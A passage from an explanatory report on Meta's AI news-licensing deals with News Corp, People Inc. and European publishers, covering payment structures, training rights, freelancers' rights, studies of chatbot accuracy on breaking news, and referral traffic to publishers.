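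Meta may also be paying to avoid a lawsuit, as well as for the articles. Thomson calls his approach to AI companies "a woo and a sue strategy", in which those that come forward to pay get a discount and those that resist face a penalty, according to Engadget's *Meta signs a multimillion dollar AI licensing deal with News Corp* (2026). Neither company has disclosed whether Meta got such a discount, or whether the agreement settles any claim about News Corp articles Meta may have already used.

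### People Inc.'s flat fee

People Inc., one of the December 2025 partners, has disclosed how its payment works, but News Corp has not. Jon Roberts, People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, called the agreement a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal", Davies reports. This means Meta pays a set amount and can use the articles as often as it likes.

People Inc. has not disclosed how much Meta pays it. It reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for July to September 2026 and named Meta and Apple News, Apple's news app, as significant contributors. That figure covers three months and all its licensing partners, so it isn't comparable to News Corp's $50 million, which covers a year and Meta alone.

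The change from a year earlier only slightly narrows the range of possible figures for Meta's payment. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 49% rise in licensing revenue, which works out to about $17 million for the quarter. Meta had not yet signed its deal in the earlier period, so its whole payment is new money. If other licensing income had stayed level, Meta's payment would be about $17 million. But Apple News and other partners also paid more, which would make Meta's part smaller, and a drop in some other source would make it larger. Companies also do not always record licence fees evenly over a contract. News Corp, for instance, mentioned that the timing of licensing revenue had boosted Dow Jones's results in an earlier quarter.

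People Inc.'s accounts give no figure for Meta, but they show why a publisher would want such deals. The company's digital revenue grew by $5.3 million, to $288.5 million. Without the increase in licensing, it would have fallen by about $12 million, because digital advertising shrank 8% as fewer people visited the company's websites.

### Who gains if people ask more questions?

People Inc. licensed its articles to OpenAI for a lump sum. In 2025 it also joined a marketplace in which Microsoft pays according to use, which Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* describes as an "a la carte" model. The first buyer in that marketplace was Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

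Whether a publisher is paid a flat fee or per use determines who bears the risk if usage is higher or lower than expected. Suppose a publisher can choose between $10 million a year and one cent each time an assistant uses one of its articles (both prices are invented). The two options pay the same at one billion uses a year, which is the flat fee divided by the price per use.

| Uses in a year | Flat fee | Payment per use | Better for the publisher |
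|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | $10 million | $5 million | Flat fee |
| 1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | Neither |
| 3 billion | $10 million | $30 million | Payment per use |

With a flat fee, the AI company pays too much if few people ask its assistant about the news and too little if many do. The publisher may even lose money as usage grows, if people read the assistant's answers instead of visiting its site. Payment per use would partly compensate it for those lost visits.

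A contract with a maximum can combine fixed and usage-based payments. If News Corp's agreement did so, News Corp would earn less in a year of low usage, and no more than $50 million in a year of high usage. If the annual payment is fixed, News Corp has the same protection as People Inc. The reported terms are consistent with either arrangement.

At a hypothetical price of one cent per use, $50 million would pay for five billion uses a year, or about 14 million a day. Nobody outside the two companies knows how often Meta AI's answers draw on The Times or The Wall Street Journal, so outsiders can't calculate what Meta pays per use or whether News Corp would do better with another kind of contract.

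The form of payment may also affect which articles people see. Under a flat fee, Meta pays nothing extra each time it bases an answer on a publisher's articles. If it paid per use, it would have a reason to prefer a free page on the same subject, or to answer from the model's parameters without searching. A publisher that mainly wants its name and links to appear often might therefore accept a flat fee, even a fairly low one.

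Payment per use also requires the two sides to agree on what counts as a use. An assistant may search hundreds of pages, open five and cite two. The contract would have to specify which of these the AI company pays for, and the publisher would have to trust the company's records or have a right to inspect them.

Payment per use hardly works for training, because nobody can count how often an article in the training text has influenced an answer. A publisher would therefore normally sell training rights for a fixed sum. This may be one reason to prefer a flat fee in a contract that covers both training and retrieval.

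A flat fee protects a publisher from low usage only until the contract ends. If few people have asked for its articles by then, Meta can offer less or let the agreement lapse, as it did with the publishers it once paid for Facebook's news section. High usage would help the publisher negotiate a better price if the contract gives it the right to see the usage figures.

### Do the deals include training?

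The evidence that Meta may train on its partners' articles is strongest for News Corp, though it comes from Bruell's unnamed sources. She reported that Meta can retrieve new material and can use other content, such as archives, for training. TheWrap later wrote more broadly that Meta could train on News Corp's American and British content, while The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* kept Bruell's distinction.

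Davies writes that Meta made the December deals to incorporate the partners' content into Llama, its language model at the time. That could mean training, but it could also be a loose description of retrieval. People Inc.'s "flat access" could likewise be for either purpose.

Meta's March post does not show whether Le Figaro, Prisa and Süddeutsche Zeitung sold Meta the right to train on their articles or only to retrieve them. The post doesn't mention training, but it covers News Corp in the same words, and News Corp's contract reportedly does include training. The publishers' robots.txt files wouldn't reliably settle the question either, because a newspaper can block Meta's training crawler and still send Meta its archive under a contract.

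Whether a deal covers training as well as retrieval affects its fair price, because a publisher can end retrieval when the contract ends but cannot remove its archive from a trained model. Neither Meta nor News Corp has published the wording that determines whether Meta may keep using such a model after the contract ends, or train later models on the same text. If News Corp's agreement allows this, part of the $50 million a year pays for use that News Corp cannot revoke, and a price that would be fair for three years of access alone would be too low.

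### Le Figaro, Prisa and Süddeutsche Zeitung

Meta did not disclose the terms of its agreements with the three European publishers. To judge them, an outsider would need to know at least the size of the fee, whether it is fixed, whether it covers archives and AI training, and whether Meta must report how often it uses the articles.

News Corp's price is a poor guide to the other three publishers' prices. Its deal covers several large titles in English, the language of Meta's home market, and the company has openly threatened to sue AI firms. Le Figaro and Süddeutsche Zeitung are single national newspapers in smaller language markets. But Meta had fewer partners to choose from in French, Spanish and German, which may have strengthened the three publishers' position. Prices would also depend on the subjects each publisher covers. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers whom Davies interviewed,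 thinks good product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features, so Meta may value more than a newspaper's political reporting.

As a listed company, Prisa has to publish accounts, but the American examples suggest that these may not reveal much about what Meta pays. News Corp and People Inc. are also listed, and both combine Meta's payments with other licensing income when they discuss their results. Some publishers do not announce their deals at all. The magazine company Condé Nast's agreement with Meta became public in November 2026 only because two people familiar with the matter told Davies that its departing chief executive, Roger Lynch, had mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people.

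This secrecy favours Meta, which knows what it has offered every publisher, while each publisher knows only its own offer. News Corp's leaked price reduces that advantage a little, mainly for publishers that resemble News Corp. The Decoder argues that negotiating contracts one by one divides the industry and makes it harder for publishers to press for better conditions together. But a large publisher may do better alone than in a group, particularly if it can afford a long lawsuit. The Decoder's argument applies most clearly to smaller newspapers, which have no comparable price to cite and little power to refuse.

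### Do journalists get a share?

Journalists' claim to Meta's money depends partly on what the payment is for. The EU's 2019 copyright directive entitles them to an appropriate share of what platforms pay publishers for related rights. If a contract treats part of Meta's fee as payment for those rights, journalists in France, Spain and Germany have a legal claim to some of it. A fee for delivering articles in a feed, or for permission to train on an archive, may not give them the same claim.

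Unlike staff, freelancers must grant a newspaper the necessary rights before it can license their work to an AI company. In September 2026 a Munich court ruled on the standard terms Süddeutsche Zeitung uses to obtain rights from its freelancers. The trade union ver.di and the German Journalists' Association had challenged the terms, which required freelancers, among other things, to let the publisher use their work for AI training and in AI applications and to hand over research material.

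The court prohibited several clauses, according to *Gericht kassiert unfaire Klauseln* (2026), an article in ver.di's own magazine, Menschen Machen Medien. It ruled the clause granting rights invalid because it was too hard to understand. That clause covered facts, events, companies and people as far as possible, and in some cases research documents. The court also struck down a clause requiring freelancers to give the publisher records of their prompts whenever they used AI, because the requirement had no limit in time or content.

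The case touches on AI licensing but does not decide whether the newspaper may license freelancers' articles to Meta. The court objected to how the publisher had worded its claim to the rights, and the magazine does not mention Meta or report a finding that freelancers cannot grant rights for AI training. The case number dates from 2025, so Süddeutsche Zeitung already wanted AI rights from its freelancers before Meta named it as a partner. That does not show it was planning to sell those rights to Meta.

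The ruling is not yet final. If it stands, the newspaper won't be able to rely on its terms to license freelancers' work until it makes them clearer, and it may have to leave some articles out of an AI deal until it has the rights to them. Freelancers would not automatically receive any of Meta's money, but they would know more precisely what the publisher was asking them to sell and could ask for a higher fee.

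## Do licensed news sources reduce errors about breaking events?

Licensed articles can prevent some of an AI assistant's errors about the news, but probably only a minority. These errors usually come from missing information, a wrong source or misreporting.

An assistant can get a breaking event wrong because neither the model's parameters nor the pages its software can find contain an accurate account of it. The software can also pick an unreliable page, or a reliable page about something slightly different. Even when the software finds the right article, the model can misreport what the article says.

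A licensing deal mainly addresses missing information. The publisher can supply, within minutes, articles that a paywall or crawler block would otherwise keep out. A deal reduces wrong-source errors only if the software ranks the partner's article first when it is the best one. Misreporting comes from how the model handles text, so a licence does little to prevent it.

No published study appears to compare Meta AI's accuracy before and after the March 2026 deals, or its answers from partners' articles with its other answers. The best evidence comes from Meta AI's known mistakes and from tests of other assistants, including some whose makers also pay publishers.

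### Meta AI's documented mistakes

After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, Meta AI would not answer some users' questions about the shooting, and a few of its answers stated that the attack had never happened. Later that month, Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice-president for global policy, wrote in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024) that chatbots are not always reliable about breaking news because their answers depend on training data from before the event. The first reports were also confused, and conspiracy theories were spreading. Meta had therefore programmed the assistant to give a generic reply instead of risking a false one. Kaplan admitted that the company should have updated the replies sooner.

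This explanation is incomplete. Meta AI could already search Bing, and by late July 2024 free reports of the shooting were online, so ordinary web pages could have supplied the information the model lacked without a licence. Kaplan did not explain why the assistant's search had failed to correct the false answers.

The same is probably true of the simple mistakes that Engadget recalled from 2024, such as failing to name the Speaker of the House. They predate Muse Spark by more than a year, so they don't show how well the assistant performs now.

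By 2025 the problem had shifted towards unreliable sources. That August NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested how often ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news. Meta AI did so in 40% of its answers, including one about a fabricated Moldovan story, according to Desmarais (2025). The average for all ten was 35%. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the errors to web searches that returned unreliable pages, which the models treated as credible. This test also predates Muse Spark.

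The most recent documented mistake is from July 2026, four months after the deals. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes an experiment by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They then asked six chatbots, including Meta AI, all 30 questions in English.

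*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots together debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). Ordinary search engines did worse. In 18 of 120 searches (15%), the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. Meta AI was among the chatbots that rejected a false claim that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had shelled.

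Meta AI did worse on a question about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake Le Point video that pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a warning is better than none but may come too late to help.

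This looks like a wrong-source error, and it shows the limits of buying articles one publisher at a time. Le Point is not among Meta's named partners. With a complete feed of Le Point's articles, Meta's software could have confirmed that the magazine never ran the story, but only if Meta had built such a check. Articles from Le Figaro would have helped only if Le Figaro had reported that the video was fake.

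### How much of the problem is missing information?

The most detailed evidence on the causes of such errors comes from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they produced 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages, including French but not Spanish or German. They put all 2,100 questions to six models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each with web search, but did not test Meta AI.

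The models answered 88.1% of the questions correctly on average. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6%, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini did worst, with 69.0%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so their current assistants would probably score higher.

Suzgun and colleagues then had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories. The categories fit the three kinds of error fairly well, except for one that covers answers in the wrong format.

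| Kind of error | What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Wrong source | The search found a page on the same topic with different details | 32.7% |
| Misreporting | The model misread the article, confused people or dates, dropped a qualification or put its own reasoning above the evidence | 19.3% |
| Wrong format | The model had the right information but gave an answer that the scoring program could not use | 9.2% |

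The figure for missing information overstates how many errors licences could have prevented, because it includes cases where the article was on the open web but the search failed to find it. Even if licences had prevented every error in that figure, average accuracy would have risen only from 88.1% to 92.7%.

Licences could also prevent some errors that come from using the wrong source. For one question, the correct answer came from a BBC Hindi article that put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The models answered from English-language pages that gave 10–12%. A BBC feed would have included the right article, though the software would still have had to choose it over the English pages.

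These results seem to contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that the strongest systems' errors arose mainly after retrieval, but the two studies may classify some errors differently. If the software retrieves both the right page and a conflicting one, and the model uses the conflicting page, one researcher could call it a retrieval error and another a reasoning error. Both studies found that using the wrong page was a common problem, which licensing more articles would not necessarily solve.

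Multiple-choice scores also overstate how accurate assistants are in ordinary use. On 6 April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues gave the models one day's questions with and without answer options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% when the models had to write their own answers.

Long answers contain more claims that could be wrong. In a Forum AI study, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That rate is compatible with high accuracy on single facts. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with nine claims would have a 37% chance of at least one error. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on various news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, but did not test Meta AI.

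### The best case for licensing

Models clearly answer better when they have recent reporting. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service with web search turned off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing.

A few good articles may make a large difference when reliable coverage is scarce. According to Abu-Fadel, Wack and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, which could explain part of the gap.

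The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) came closer to a before-and-after test. From February 2026 it asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but not Meta AI, about false claims and fake images before and after publishing its own fact checks. It recorded 39 major errors in all. Answers often improved after publication, but two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Full Fact's articles may not have caused the improvement, since other outlets may have covered the same claims in the meantime.

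NewsGuard (2025) audited 11 models in June 2025 and found that they repeated false claims or gave no answer 40% of the time. It noted that false claims about breaking events often spread before accurate reporting was available. A licensed feed could shorten the wait for accurate reporting but not remove it, because reporters still need time to find out what happened.

All these results support giving models access to good reporting, but they do not show that an AI company has to pay for it. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC in the February 2026 test, possibly because the BBC restricts AI crawlers. It still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, because other websites had the same facts. A licensed account of an event adds little when many outlets report it for free.

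A licence should help most when a newspaper reports facts that no other outlet has published, or publishes them only behind its paywall. Suzgun and colleagues found that failed searches were concentrated on local details and on people and organisations that few outlets cover. El País and Süddeutsche Zeitung report many of these details about Spain and Germany. If Meta receives their full articles, its assistant could correctly answer questions about a Spanish region or a Bavarian town that it would otherwise get wrong. This is the strongest argument for the European deals, although nobody has tested it on Meta AI.

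### Did assistants handle licensed publishers' articles better?

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested this most directly, as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes. In February 2025, the center's researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

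The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity's free version to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its responses. The researchers did not test Meta AI, and developers have since replaced many of the tested models.

Licensing deals made no consistent difference. Time magazine had agreements with OpenAI and Perplexity, and the tools identified its articles more accurately than most publishers'. OpenAI's agreement with Hearst covered the San Francisco Chronicle, but ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten Chronicle articles and didn't link to it. Perplexity Pro cited copies on other websites for three of ten articles from the Texas Tribune, a Perplexity partner. An earlier Tow Center study, from November 2024, also found that ChatGPT could misattribute or misrepresent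 publishers' work whether or not they allowed OpenAI's crawlers, Columbia Journalism Review reported.

The test is limited evidence about licensing because it covered only ten articles per publisher, and the licensed publishers may differ from the others in ways that affect the results. Identifying an article from an excerpt is also a different task from answering a question about the news. Still, the results show that a contract alone does not make an assistant recognise a partner's article. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told the researchers that the AI companies intended to present partners' content accurately but had not promised to be right every time.

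OpenAI had signed 17 news licensing deals by February 2025, but a year later its GPT-5 answered 85.0% of the BBC questions correctly, a lower share than any model from the other three companies. This is weak evidence that licensing doesn't reduce errors, because the questions came from the BBC rather than OpenAI's partners, and it is unclear whether the version of GPT-5 that developers use has access to the partners' articles.

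Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, is a closer parallel to Meta's European deals because Mistral has an agreement with the French news agency Agence France-Presse. NewsGuard's *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted* reports that Le Chat repeated false claims in 17 of 30 French answers (57%) in an April 2026 audit. It did so for one of ten innocent questions, seven of ten questions that assumed the claim was true, and nine of ten prompts written with malicious intent.

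An ordinary user would therefore see falsehoods far less than 57% of the time. But people who have heard a false rumour often ask questions that assume it is true, and Le Chat usually failed on those despite the AFP agreement. NewsGuard did not test Le Chat without AFP's articles, so the agreement may still have prevented some errors.

False assumptions also reduced accuracy in the February 2026 study. Suzgun and colleagues tested four of the study's models on questions about American and Canadian news in which they had changed a detail, such as who had done something or when. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. One article, for example, described the nine people who had died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. A question asked instead about the six survivors, and one of the wrong options described the dead. A model that chose that option could have retrieved the right article and still misreported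 it.

Some misleading answers contain no factual errors. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent credibility to conspiracy theories. An assistant could mislead readers in the same way with accurate facts from a licensed newspaper.

### When more sources lead to more false claims

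NewsGuard's audits show how Meta's plan to add more kinds of news sources could go wrong. Between August 2024 and August 2025, most leading chatbots gained or expanded web search. The share of answers that repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

NewsGuard correctly reports that the chatbots' rate of false information nearly doubled, but it leaves out an improvement. Its figures imply that the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. With web search, the chatbots answered questions they would have declined before, some correctly and some not. Whether that is progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, and it may be much worse for a breaking event such as the shooting of a presidential candidate.

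In January 2026, 11 chatbots including Meta AI repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, a lower rate than in the August audit, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested different claims in the two audits, so the drop may not be a real improvement. NewsGuard tested Meta AI again in May 2026, after the March deals, but distributes the results only on request. Even Meta AI's score from that audit would not isolate the effect of the deals, because Meta was switching the assistant to Muse Spark at about the same time.

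Licensed articles are much less likely than random web pages to contain planted falsehoods, so they could reduce this risk if the assistant relied on them. The European media project ChatEurope has a chatbot that bases its answers only on verified news articles. Such a chatbot avoids most propaganda sites but has no sources for subjects its publishers have not covered. Meta AI appears to draw on the open web and public posts too, so adding four reliable publishers does not remove the unreliable sources.

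### Tests in French, Spanish and German

No public test appears to have measured Meta AI's accuracy on French, Spanish or German news after March 2026. The earlier tests in those languages either left out Meta AI or reported only an average across many chatbots.

The largest study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% contained major factual errors, including outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, according to the EBU's press release (2025).

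The German results were slightly worse than average. The international broadcaster DW found significant problems in 53% of the answers to its questions and accuracy problems in 29%. One answer named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. Any German news site could have supplied the right name for free, so preventing this error did not require a licence either.

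The answers in the EBU and BBC study date from 2025, and the AI companies have since replaced the models that produced them. The study did not compare licensed and unlicensed publishers. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and there is no sign that it has published newer ones.

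In early 2025, shortly before Meta AI became available in the European Union, NewsGuard tested it and nine other chatbots in seven languages, including French, German and Spanish. The chatbots repeated a false claim or gave no answer 48% of the time in Spanish, 43% in both German and English, and about 34% in French, according to the American Social Science Research Council. These figures are averages for all ten chatbots, and Meta AI has changed models since.

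The tests below differ in what they measured, but none of them compared licensed and unlicensed sources in Meta AI's answers.

| Test | Date of answers | Meta AI tested? | Languages | Did licensed publishers do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, seven-language audit | Early 2025 | Yes | Seven, including French, Spanish and German | Not compared |
| Columbia Journalism Review | February 2025 | No | English | Not consistently |
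| EBU and BBC | 2025 | No | 14, including German | Not compared |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | No | Six, including French | Not compared |
| Full Fact | From February 2026 | No | English | Not compared |
| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | Yes | English | Not compared |

The newest French results, from February 2026, are fairly encouraging. Accuracy on questions from BBC Afrique, the BBC's French-language service for Africa, was within about two percentage points of accuracy in English. Wrong sources caused 39.5% of the French errors, compared with 32.7% across all six languages. If Meta AI behaves similarly, Le Figaro's articles would help most when the software might otherwise use an English-language page with different details. But stories for readers in Africa may be harder or easier to find than stories about France.

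In August 2026, the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV asked chatbots to make fake news graphics, and only Meta AI refused (Zahn, 2026, *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*). Refusing is a useful safeguard against forgery, but the test did not measure whether Meta AI gets real news right.

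## Do the links bring publishers new readers?

Meta promises publishers new audiences on the theory that its assistant reaches people who would not otherwise have visited their sites. For example, a woman in Seville might ask Meta AI on WhatsApp why her city has restricted water use and get an answer that draws on an El País article. If she taps the link, El País gains a visitor who had not planned to open the newspaper.

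The opposing argument is that a good answer leaves readers no reason to tap the link. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) contrasts search engines, which mainly send people to publishers through links, with chatbots, which can answer questions directly. On this view, the better Meta AI becomes at summarising El País, the fewer people will need to visit the newspaper's site.

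Both arguments can be right about different people, so El País has to consider the net effect. Some people who ask Meta AI about a story click through to the newspaper, and some would have visited it if they had had no assistant to ask. The newspaper gains visits overall only if the first group is larger.

### Who asks AI assistants about the news?

Each week, 10% of people used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter in the annual Digital News Report from Oxford's Reuters Institute. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. The growth came partly from Southern Europe and Latin America, where Prisa has its readers. Press Gazette noted that use was not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States.

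Young people are the most likely to use chatbots for news (17% of the youngest age group, compared with 5% of the oldest). That supports Meta's argument if a partner's existing readers are mostly older. But 18% of the heaviest news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day, so many of the people who ask chatbots about news probably visit news sites already.

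The chapter is about standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini and gives no separate figure for Meta AI. Unlike ChatGPT, which people open on purpose, Meta AI appears in apps they already use to talk to friends. Meta AI's users may therefore be less interested in news than ChatGPT's, and more of them may be new to a partner publisher, but there is no public data on this.

The Reuters Institute also asked people how often they clicked through to original news sources. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often did so from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure was 3% in Spain and 1% in the United Kingdom. Only 9% of respondents across the 27 markets used chatbots for news, which explains much of the gap. Among chatbot users, 42% said they always or often clicked through, according to the Global Investigative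 Journalism Network.

Of the people who clicked through from chatbots, 51% wanted more detail, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media. Chatbot users were more likely to want to verify the news or learn about its source. This suggests that chatbot answers satisfy some of the curiosity that used to bring readers to an article, and that some people click because they doubt the answer.

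*Google may buy publishers time* (Buttle, 2026) reports a study by Buttle's consultancy and the polling company Ipsos for the Association of Online Publishers. For the kinds of search that matter most to British publishers, 26% of consumers said they would click at least one news or media link in ChatGPT, compared with 37% in AI Mode (Google's conversational search) and 41% in Google results without an AI summary.

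Measured click rates are far lower than these survey responses suggest. The Reuters Institute warns that people may overstate how often they click. "Often" also doesn't specify a share of answers, so someone who reads 50 AI answers a month and opens five articles might reasonably choose it.

### Clicks from summaries in search results

The best public browsing data cover AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above many search results, but not Meta AI or any other chat assistant. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center used software on the devices of 900 American adults to record the pages they visited in March 2025 (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). The researchers then collected the results pages for 68,879 different searches and checked where each person went next.

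About 18% of the searches produced a summary. People clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there was none. They stopped browsing altogether in 26% of visits with a summary, compared with 16% without one.

The 1% figure may be slightly low, because Chapekis and colleagues checked only the first three sources in each summary and collected the results pages in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. The comparison also doesn't prove that summaries caused people to click less, since Google shows them for particular kinds of question, though the differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and wording of searches and for individual habits.

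A randomised field experiment cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) also found that Google's AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%. Users were no more satisfied with the results.

Google's account is more favourable. In December 2026 it began showing publishers how many clicks they get from its AI features. It also announced that half of the sites appearing in those features daily have a higher click rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, did not see this on most of the sites he checked, though he warns that they are not a representative sample. Between the two periods he compared, every site appeared more often in AI features, but the click rate fell for most of them.

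These results apply only partly to Meta AI. Google restricts its summaries for searches about breaking news and shows a row of headlines instead, so the Pew data offer little evidence about the questions Meta most wants its partners to help answer. Search results also include about ten other links. In a chat, the assistant's links may be the only ones, so people might click each one more often, or they might ask the assistant another question instead. The Reuters Institute found that follow-up questions were the most common use of chatbots for news, reported by 42% of users.

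### Visits from chat assistants

News sites get very few of their visitors from chat assistants. *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives figures from the web analytics company Similarweb for the 50 largest American news sites. Generative AI accounted for an average of 0.4% of their visits, while their traffic from unpaid search results had fallen by 42% since July 2024.

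Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of publishers, also found that chatbots did not make up for the loss. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, but all chatbots together produced less than 1% of publishers' page views, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

The share may be even smaller in Europe. In the first half of 2026, AI apps supplied 0.05% of external referrals to the European sites that TollBit tracks, compared with 0.16% in North America, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. At the European rate, a site with a million monthly visits from other sites and apps would get 500 of them from AI. But TollBit's sample has only 456 European publishers and may not be typical.

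According to TollBit data reported in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, the click rate for links from AI tools fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% in the fourth. For sites with AI licensing deals, the rate fell from 8.8% in the first quarter to 1.33% in the fourth.

Licensing deals do not protect publishers from low referrals, as Digiday concludes, but at the end of 2025 the licensed sites' click rate was still about five times the overall rate. Contracts that require prominent links might explain some of the difference. Reputation might too, because AI companies tend to sign well-known publishers, whose links people may be more willing to click.

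Only one of these datasets, DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026), has a finding about Meta by name. It covers more than 400 companies, not only publishers. Meta's two main AI crawlers made 9.1 billion requests to their sites between April and June, more than half of all AI traffic on DataDome's network, but Meta sent "almost no real visitors back". ChatGPT accounted for 80–88% of visits from AI tools each month. Anthropic's Claude, which has far fewer users than Meta AI, sent 876,000 visits.

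DataDome gives no number for Meta, and it sells tools for controlling bots, so it benefits when publishers worry about them. More than half of Meta's requests came from the crawler that collects training text, which nobody would expect to produce visits. DataDome may also have missed some clicks. In 2024, Meta AI opened links inside the Meta app, and if it still does, a website might record the visitor as coming from Facebook or WhatsApp. Even so, the data cover the first three full months after the March announcement and show no sign of a large new audience.

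None of the partners appears to have published a count of visits from Meta AI. Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, has been the most positive. In April 2026 he reported significant new revenue, including from new subscribers, after the paper's agreements with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta (Brooker, 2026, *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive*). His statement doesn't show how much of the revenue came from Meta, or how it was split between readers and licence fees.

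### What one million answers might bring

A rough calculation shows how much the links could be worth. Suppose Meta AI gives one million answers about the news, each with a link to the same newspaper. If each visitor sees five advertisements and advertisers pay $10 per thousand views, the newspaper earns 5 cents per visit. If one visitor in 1,000 also subscribes, and each subscription brings in $100, that adds an average of 10 cents per visit.

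All those figures are invented. The click rates in the table are TollBit's measurements for AI tools in general, and the calculation assumes they are clicks per answer.

| Click rate | Where TollBit measured it | Visits | Advertising | Subscriptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | Overall, late 2025 | 2,700 | $135 | $270 | $405 |
| 0.8% | Overall, spring 2025 | 8,000 | $400 | $800 | $1,200 |
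| 1.33% | Sites with AI deals, late 2025 | 13,300 | $665 | $1,330 | $1,995 |
| 8.8% | Sites with AI deals, early 2025 | 88,000 | $4,400 | $8,800 | $13,200 |

The total rises in proportion to the click rate, so the highest total is about 33 times the lowest. People told Ipsos they would click 26% of the time in ChatGPT. At that rate, the newspaper would get 260,000 visits worth $39,000. The 1.33% rate is probably the most suitable for a Meta partner, because it is the latest one for licensed publishers. DataDome's findings suggest that Meta AI's rate could be lower.

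For a large publisher, the licence fee is likely to matter much more than the visits. Meta reportedly pays News Corp up to $50 million a year. At 15 cents a visit, News Corp would need 333 million visits a year to earn that much. With a click rate of 1.33%, Meta AI would have to link to News Corp titles in 25 billion answers a year, or about two a month for each of its billion monthly users.

The table also leaves out lost visits. If 2% of the people who asked would otherwise have gone to the newspaper's site, the newspaper would have had 20,000 visits without the assistant. At a click rate of 1.33%, it would get 13,300 instead, which is 6,700 fewer, but all 13,300 would look like a gain in its statistics.

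A newspaper that refused to sign would not necessarily get those readers back. When many outlets report the same event, Meta AI can answer from another outlet's article, and the newspaper loses the visit without getting a link or a fee. A single publisher can therefore be better off with a deal even if AI assistants reduce traffic to publishers as a whole.

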